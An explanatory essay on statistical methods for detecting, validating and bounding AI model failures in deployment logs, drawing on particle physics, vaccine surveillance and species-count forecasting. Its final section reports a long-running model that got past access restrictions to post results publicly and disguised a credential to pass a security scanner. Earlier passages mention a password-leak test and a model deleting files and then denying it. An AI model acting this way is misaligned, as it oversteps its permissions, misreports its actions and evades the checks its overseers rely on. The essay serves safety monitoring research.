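If a fixed grader can apply any short description to any reply, an analyst can make an extreme correction that covers all such descriptions. There are 2^200 descriptions of 200 bits, so Bonferroni would allow each a false-positive risk of about 3 in 10^62. If ten instances of some behaviour are expected from the old logs, finding 100 in the new ones would still be statistically significant. This tenfold increase would be convincing however the analyst came up with the description, but a fivefold increase would not.

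### Why flagged behaviours look more common than they are

An analyst who measures a rate using the same logs that raised the alarm will usually overestimate it. Among unchanged clusters that reach 16 instances by luck, the average count is about 17, so a typical false alarm looks like a 70% increase.

Real changes that trigger the alarm also look larger than they are. If a behaviour has doubled, its expected count is 20, but it triggers the corrected alarm only in samples where it appears at least 28 times. The average count in those samples is about 30. The company would conclude that the behaviour had tripled, and next month's count would probably be about a third lower. A stricter threshold makes this bias worse, because only samples with even higher counts reach it.

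### Finding on one part and measuring on another

The remedy is to search for failures in one part of the logs and measure them in another. The analyst can read the first part freely, because nothing they do there affects the counts in the second. Only the hypotheses they test on the second part need a correction, and the search no longer biases the measured rates.

Searching half the replies for failures and measuring their rates in the other half works well for common behaviours but less well for rare ones. Suppose a failure appears four times in 700,000 replies. If someone had described it beforehand, the 95% range for its rate would be about 1.6 to 15 in a million. With the replies split, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the searched half contains none of the four instances. If each half contains two, the range measured on the second half is 0.7 to 21 in a million. If a failure appears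 only once and reviewers find it, the other half contains no instances, so the rule of three gives only an upper bound of 8.6 in a million, twice the bound for a clean sample of 700,000.

Some methods reuse the data to lessen this disadvantage. In k-folding, an analyst divides the data into several parts and examines each one using a model trained on the others. Grosso and colleagues warn that the results are still slightly biased, because the models share most of their training data. AI companies can more simply search March's conversations for failures and measure their rate in April's, if people use the model in much the same way in both months.

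*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out what else changes when developers modify a model. The researchers gave prompts on many topics to the original and the modified model. For each topic, a language model read about 20 pairs of replies and wrote one hypothesis about how the two models differed. Another language model then used the hypothesis to score held-out replies without knowing which model had written them. The researchers kept the hypotheses that passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%.

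One of the modified models had received ten factual edits, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. In one set of tests, an average of 37 of 50 hypotheses passed. Some described a side effect that few people would have thought to look for, in which the model drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union and described entertainers as political figures. Another model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses about its answers to questions on personality and values passed, which suggests that the method doesn't readily report differences that aren't there. On a different set of prompts, about ten of 50 passed, and these described vaguer and less accurate answers.

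Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss rare failures, because it examines typical replies. For the Harry Potter model, a judge using a hypothesis that passed could pick out the modified model's reply from a pair about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A failure in one reply in 1,000 would raise the judge's accuracy from 50% to only 50.05%.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured what happens without such tests. They had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as an image generator drawing too many cats of one colour or a chatbot writing longer recipes in French than in English. The investigating models decided for themselves which patterns were real. The researchers tried to reproduce each one with 100 new queries, and estimated that between 40% and 95% of the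 reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

When the researchers used half the queries to find patterns and half to test them, with a correction for multiple comparisons, the false discovery rate fell to about their 10% target, but true discoveries also fell by 36% on average. Part of this loss comes from having to set a maximum number of hypotheses beforehand, and a method that adjusts to the number actually tested found more true patterns. The researchers could also request as many new replies as their budget allowed, while a company with only stored logs has a fixed number of instances.

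### Looking elsewhere in particle physics

Physicists have dealt with this problem for decades. To look for a new particle, they calculate a mass from the debris of each collision and plot the results. A new particle would show up as a bump. If theory doesn't predict the particle's mass, they have to search the whole range, which makes them more likely to find a bump somewhere by chance. They call this the look-elsewhere effect.

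In 1968, the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. An upward fluctuation of four standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so he expected several false bumps that large each year. He advised theorists to wait for nearly five standard deviations. Five is now the usual threshold for a discovery, and among 100,000 potential bumps a year, chance alone would produce one that large about once every 35 years.

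The trial factor is the probability of a fluctuation anywhere in the range divided by its probability at one chosen mass. Bonferroni would multiply by the number of masses tested, but neighbouring masses share many of the same collisions, so the tests overlap. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, showed that in the most common case the trial factor for a large fluctuation is approximately

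1 + 1.25 × R × Z

where R is the effective number of independent regions in the range and Z is the size of the fluctuation in standard deviations. It grows with Z partly because a physicist can also shift the assumed mass slightly to fit the bump better.

To estimate R, a physicist simulates the experiment without a new particle and counts how often the test result rises above a low level as the assumed mass changes. In one example, Gross and Vitells needed only 100 simulations to estimate R at 5.58. A fluctuation of four standard deviations then has a trial factor of 1 + 1.25 × 5.58 × 4, or about 29. The probability of a fluctuation at least that large, in either direction, is 6.3 in 100,000 at a fixed mass and about 1.8 in 1,000 anywhere in the range. For large fluctuations, the method's results closely matched those from about a million simulations.

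In their 2012 paper on the discovery of the Higgs boson, physicists on CERN's ATLAS experiment reported a bump in their data with a significance of 5.9 standard deviations at its own mass. Correcting for a search from 110 to 600 GeV, a unit of mass in particle physics, reduced this to 5.1. The trial factor was about 100, but the evidence was still strong after the correction.

Other searches cover many kinds of collision at once. The CDF experiment in the United States sorted collisions into 399 classes and scanned 5,036 plots for anything unusual. Physicists can correct such a search by repeating the whole search on simulated data without new particles and recording the most striking result each time. The most striking result in the real data has to stand out from these simulated results.

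Even physicists can disagree about the trial factor, which corrects for how many places someone has looked. One team used a trial factor of 5 when it claimed growing evidence for a new particle with a mass of about 151 GeV. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) calculated about 12 instead. It also pointed out that the team's analysis plan was unknown, so the team's choice of tests and data could have added look-elsewhere effects that nobody could calculate.

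### Scanning every diagnosis after a vaccination

Vaccine researchers usually choose which illnesses to monitor, and for how long after the injection. The tree-based scan statistic lets them search much more widely. In *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trace the method to Martin Kulldorff's 2003 study of deaths from occupational disease. They found 44 published studies about the method, 16 of which applied it to vaccine safety.

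The tree is a classification of diagnoses. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives paralytic ileus, a failure of the bowel to move its contents, as an example of a leaf, and diseases of the digestive system as one of the largest branches. The scan tests both, and the groups in between, so it can detect a large increase in one rare diagnosis or a small increase spread over many related ones. Researchers don't have to choose how finely to group the diagnoses.

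One version also searches for the period in which cases cluster. Suppose 56 vaccinated people develop hives during the 56 days after their injection. If the vaccine has no effect on hives, the cases should be spread evenly, at about seven a week. A scan might find 20 in the second week. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* explains that the scan compares different periods in the same people's lives, so lasting differences between people, such as their sex or a chronic illness, can't produce the cluster.

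To correct for all these comparisons, a computer scatters the cases at random over the follow-up period, repeats the whole scan, and records the strongest cluster anywhere on the tree. It does this perhaps 999 times. A cluster in the real data raises an alarm if it is stronger than the strongest cluster in at least 95% of the random data sets. Overlapping diagnoses tend to rise and fall together in the random data too, so the correction is milder than Bonferroni's.

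The scans can be very large. *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* reports a search for more than 60,000 possible adverse events during 56 days of follow-up in people aged five and over.

*Tree-based data mining for safety assessment of first COVID-19 booster doses* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2023) describes the alarms from an earlier scan. One was for a cluster of hives, allergy and rash that began some time after the Moderna booster, a reaction that doctors had already reported with that vaccine. Other alarms after the Moderna and Pfizer boosters were for common or unspecified side effects. The scan also found a cluster of COVID-19 itself in the first ten days. Infections seemed concentrated in those days because the booster takes about ten days to start working and there were fewer infections afterwards, not because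 the booster caused them.

The COVID-19 cluster was not due to chance, so no correction for multiple comparisons would have removed it. Someone had to work out that it was a sign of protection. Researchers therefore treat alarms from these scans as candidates for further study.

### What AI logs lack

Physicists can compare their data with a detailed theory of what collisions should produce without a new particle, and vaccine researchers can compare the weeks after vaccination with other weeks in the same people's lives. Researchers studying AI logs often have no such baseline. If every user has the same model, the logs contain no period without it, and the previous version's logs may come from a time when users wanted different things.

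This matters most for common behaviours. Suppose a company expects 10,000 instances of some behaviour and finds 10,500 because students are preparing for exams. The standard deviation of a Poisson count with mean 10,000 is 100, so the excess is five standard deviations. Its p-value is about 3 in 10 million, low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 clusters. The test has detected a real increase, but one caused by the students rather than the AI.

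Suppose a company assigns users at random to the old or new version. If the versions behave identically, the labels that say which version wrote each reply are interchangeable. The company can then shuffle the labels by user and repeat the search many times to see how strong the largest difference is by chance. This works even for software that forms its groups after seeing the replies, because the shuffled data go through the same process. It could also provide an error rate for Hodoscope's density map, which doesn't have one. The method is hard to use when a human analyst does the search, because the analyst would have to start afresh on each of, say, 999 shuffled sets of logs.

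Vaccine researchers also have a fixed coding system. When a patient develops a rash, a doctor chooses a diagnosis from a list that existed before the vaccine, usually without knowing that researchers will count it. The scan can find an unexpected link between a vaccine and a known illness, but only if someone has diagnosed the illness. A developer could build a similar tree for AI failures, with dishonesty as a branch and invented court cases as a leaf. The scan would detect an increase at any level of the tree, but it would miss a failure that graders had coded as a satisfactory reply.

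### Alarms and upper bounds

Physicists correct for the number of masses they search when they claim a discovery, but not when they rule a particle out. Grosso and colleagues explain that a particle has only one mass, so at most one of the statements ruling it out at a particular mass can be wrong. But an AI model can have thousands of failures, so a developer who wants every upper bound to hold at once does need a correction.

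That correction loosens the bounds by a tolerable amount. If a behaviour appears ten times in 700,000 replies, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 24 in a million. Requiring the bounds to hold for all 10,000 clusters at once raises it to 46 in a million. If the behaviour never appears, the bound rises from 4.3 to 17 in a million, consistent with the slow growth of the cap on unseen types.

The correction raises the number of instances needed for an alarm by a similar factor, from 16 to 28, but this does more harm than the rise in the upper bound. A developer who can accept a rate of 24 in a million can probably accept 46, whereas the chance of noticing that a behaviour's rate has doubled falls from 84% to 5%. A search that is nearly useless for detecting moderate changes can therefore still support useful upper bounds, as long as the grader recognises the behaviour.

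### When someone can check each alarm

One example from an AI log is often enough to show that a failure occurred. If a cluster contains a reply in which the model deletes a user's files without permission and then denies it, the failure is real even if the cluster grew by chance. By contrast, a physicist usually can't tell from one collision whether it produced a new particle, and a doctor usually can't tell from one rash whether a vaccine caused it, so both need statistics.

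For this purpose, a company may be better off without a correction. In the example with 100 real doublings, the uncorrected rule produces 566 alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them takes a reviewer about 94 hours and covers 84 of the 100 behaviours that doubled. With the Bonferroni correction, checking takes less than an hour but covers only five. Grosso and colleagues make a similar distinction in physics. They see a general search for anomalies as a way to choose what to investigate, and think a discovery should be established later with independent data.

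Reading a reply can confirm that it is harmful, but not that the new version produces such replies more often. Madras and colleagues make the same distinction, between finding examples of a behaviour and discovering a pattern. A company needs the stricter statistics when it blames an update for a failure, claims to have fixed one, or checks a medical model for racial bias in its doses, because all three concern patterns.

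Readers can also see patterns that aren't there. The physicist Luis Alvarez described a computer program called GAME that hid an experimenter's real plot among a hundred simulated ones containing only random bumps. The first experimenter to use it picked two of the simulated plots as significant and dismissed the rest, including his real one.

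## Whether failure types stay the same after the logs were collected

Every bound described so far applies only to the use that produced the logs. Extending a bound to next month's conversations requires assuming that they will come from the same population, with the same failure types at the same rates. Even if they do, types missing from the logs will keep turning up, and statisticians can forecast how many. They have no comparable way to forecast types that become possible only later, when people find a new use for a model or it gets a new tool.

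### Forecasting the number of new types

Good–Turing estimation gives the chance that the next item shows a new type. In 1956, Good and Toulmin published a related formula for the number of new types in a whole new sample. If the new sample is t times as large as the old one, they expect it to contain

t × (types seen once) − t² × (types seen twice) + t³ × (types seen three times) − …

Suppose a month of logs has 12 failure types that appear once, five that appear twice, two that appear three times, and no others. For a second month of the same size, t is 1 and the forecast is 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 new types. For half a month, t is 0.5 and the forecast is 6 − 1.25 + 0.25 = 5.

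The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Suppose a type appears λ times a month on average, following a Poisson distribution. It is missing from the first month with probability e^(−λ) and appears in the new sample with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The chance that it turns up as a new type is therefore

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ) × (tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − …)

The chance that the type appears exactly once in the first month is e^(−λ)λ, the chance that it appears exactly twice is e^(−λ)λ²/2, and so on. Each term on the right is one of these chances multiplied by a power of t. Adding these terms up over all types gives the formula, so nobody needs to know λ for any type.

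*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) illustrates the formula with butterflies that the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped in Malaya in the early 1940s. In two years he caught 118 species only once, 74 twice and 44 three times. The full sum predicts 75 new species in another two years of trapping.

The forecast of nine new failure types is rough. When t is 1, every type in the record adds one to the forecast or subtracts one from it, however common the type is. If the types occur independently, the variance of the error equals the expected number of types in both months together, which is about 19 + 9 = 28. The standard deviation is about 5.3, so any number of new types from 0 to about 19 would be unsurprising. Eriksson (2026) proves in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that the error is approximately normal in large samples if each item shows at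 most one type, which justifies ranges of this kind.

A company can also use the range to test whether the population has stayed the same. If the second month contains 30 new types, either the population has changed or the reviewers have started noticing more failures or sorting them more finely.

### How far ahead the forecast reaches

The formula breaks down when the new sample is much larger than the old one, because the powers of t grow quickly. For the next five months, it predicts 60 − 125 + 250 = 185 new types. This is far too high, because the expected number of new types can't exceed t times the expected number of singletons, or about 60.

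Orlitsky and colleagues fix this by cutting the sum off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel. They prove that the result is reliable for new samples up to a certain multiple of the old sample's size, and that this multiple grows with the logarithm of that size. They also prove that no method is reliable beyond this multiple for every population. A developer with 1,000 recorded failures would need a million to double the multiple.

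Eriksson explains that to forecast beyond that, an analyst must assume something about the rare types, such as that the number of known types grows as a power of the sample size. The choice of assumption largely determines the forecast. The table below applies three assumptions to the 19 types above. For the power law, it uses Eriksson's suggested exponent, the share of known types that are singletons (12/19, or about 0.63).

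| Assumption | New types if the sample doubles | New types if it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Only 33 types exist, all equally common | 8 | 14 |
| Known types grow with the logarithm of the sample | 8 | 55 |
| Known types grow as a power of the sample | 10 | 330 |

The forecasts for a doubling almost agree, but those for a hundredfold increase differ by a factor of more than 20. A record of 19 types is too small to show which forecast is right.

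### Whether failure types run out

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that new types of failure effectively stop appearing when a company uses a model for one fixed purpose, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction. They call such a use a deployment patch. To count as fixed, a patch must keep the same kinds of input, users, knowledge sources, safety rules, standards for acceptable work and task length over a stated period. Similar tasks then recur, and so do similar failures.

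Their evidence comes from published lists of errors. ErrorAtlas, which covers 83 models and 35 data sets, sorts roughly 10,000 or more failures into 17 categories. When 14 models wrote short programs for a benchmark called HumanEval, two error types made up 86.35% of the failures. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that the number of types found in T failures is at most

A + σ × ln T

until it reaches a ceiling set by the patch. Taking A as zero, they use ErrorAtlas to calculate σ as 17/ln 10,000, or about 1.85. If discovery keeps close to this limit, finding five more types takes about e^(5/1.85), or 15, times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

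That calculation relies on a single data point, about 17 types in 10,000 failures. The paper acknowledges that the published totals "are not discovery curves", which would show how the number of types grew as researchers examined more failures. Nobody has published such a curve for any list of language-model errors. A power law also fits the data point, since 10,000^0.31 is about 17. Under that law, finding five more types would take only 2.3 times as many failures, instead of 15 times as many.

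The small number of categories also reflects how coarsely researchers sort failures. The most common error on HumanEval was AssertionError, which accounted for 63.64% of failures and usually means only that a program ran and gave a wrong answer. A new way of getting the answer wrong would go into the same category.

Developers could test the logarithmic rule on their own logs. If it holds, the expected number of singletons stays equal to σ however many failures they collect. With a σ of 1.85, they would expect about two singletons at any time, so a record with 12 would suggest that new failure types are appearing much faster than the rule predicts.

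For open-ended use, Arbuzov and colleagues conclude the opposite. No finite list of fixes can cover every type of failure if new failures keep arriving that no fix for the earlier ones would prevent. The proof assumes that such failures never stop arriving, and the paper describes the result as definitional. Whether the assumption holds for a chatbot is an empirical question, though it seems plausible when users can ask about anything.

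It may still be possible to bound the total rate of failure types even if new types never stop appearing, because the types that remain may be extremely rare. Under the logarithmic rule with 12 singletons, the number of known types grows forever, but the unseen mass is about 12 in a million after one million transcripts and 1.2 in a million after ten million. Arbuzov and colleagues make the same point about their own proof, which concerns the coverage of every type rather than the average failure rate.

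### A dangerous group missing from the test

Another way to forecast failures is to extrapolate from the worst results in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a defined behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and measure how likely each test prompt is to produce it. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still produce the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts.

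Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. If these points lie close to a straight line, extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

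In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that the forecast can be badly wrong even when the distribution stays the same. The forecast usually overestimates risk, which is the safer error. But if a small group of prompts is far more dangerous than the rest and the test set contains none of them, the forecast is too low because the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

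Two experiments addressed this problem. In the first, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract it, but about 0.32% contained text optimised by a computer to make the model leak it. The test set had 44 prompts and the simulated deployment had 891. In the second, a program had to find its way across a grid. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps and the rest had none. The test set had 96 layouts and the simulated deployment had 1,920.

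If the dangerous group makes up a share ε of the population, the chance that it is missing from m test items but present among N later ones is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

This is about 82% in both experiments, because Schwarzer and Niekum chose the numbers to make such a miss likely. In an illustration with a simpler set of prompts, the line predicted a worst score of −0.04, equivalent to a 35% chance of leaking the password, but the actual worst score was 2.6, equivalent to 93%.

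Simple counting would have been more cautious. After 96 layouts without traps, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the share of trapped layouts in the population at 3.1%, about 20 times their real share. The line's forecast is more precise only because it assumes that whatever is missing from the test resembles what is in it.

As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum trained models so that their worst scores became easier to extrapolate. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only about 1.4 for one with 8 billion. The training data included the same kind of optimised prompts, written for other passwords. A developer would therefore need examples of the dangerous group to apply the remedy, and wouldn't have them for a failure that nobody has found.

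### When people use the model differently

A larger sample of old logs will probably include a dangerous group that the test missed by bad luck, but it won't help if the failure depends on something that didn't exist when the logs were written. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, third-party tools and seasonal habits among the things that change what people send to a chatbot. They warn that deployment simulation's success across the GPT-5 series is not evidence that it would work after a sudden change in what models can do, since old conversations may not provoke the new failures.

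A developer who knows how much of the new use differs from the old can still calculate a bound. Suppose a share s of future use is new and the rest is unchanged. If the old upper bound on some failure was b, its rate is now at most

(1 − s) × b + s

because, at worst, every new item shows the failure. With b at 4.3 in a million and s at only one in 1,000, this comes to about 1,004 in a million, almost all of it from the use that the logs don't cover.

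One new feature can also bring many failure types at once. Eriksson imagines animals that all live in a single cave, so that an expedition finds either all of them or none. Earlier finds would be useless for predicting how many species the next expedition will discover. Giving a chatbot access to people's bank accounts could similarly introduce many failure types that earlier logs would not help predict.

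### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on a public website. Another time, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, so checking actions one at a time may miss what the model is doing.

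OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, gave users a better view of the model's work, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had taken misaligned actions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

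The replay tested the safeguards mainly on the kinds of failure that had prompted them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that OpenAI had not explained how it would catch behaviour it did not anticipate. The monitor may catch some, because it looks for any sign that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary, which covers much more than either incident. OpenAI accepts that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and argues for limited releases, close monitoring and the ability to pause.

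The episode also shows why a bound from short tasks can be far too low for long ones. Suppose a developer finds no instance of some failure in 700,000 independent tasks of ten steps each. The upper bound is 4.3 per million tasks, or 0.43 per million steps. If the risk per step stays the same, a task of 10,000 steps could fail 0.43% of the time, or about once in 230 tasks. The risk per step may also rise, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. And if a failure takes an hour of repeated attempts, it can't occur in a ten-minute task, no matter how many of them the developer runs.

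Old logs are more useful here if the developer counts the situations in which the failure could happen. Suppose earlier models ran into a restriction and gave up in 2% of tasks. If a more persistent model runs into restrictions in the same tasks, it can break through them in at most 2% of tasks. But people give different tasks to a model that can work for days than to one that gives up after ten minutes, so the 2% limit may not hold for the new model.
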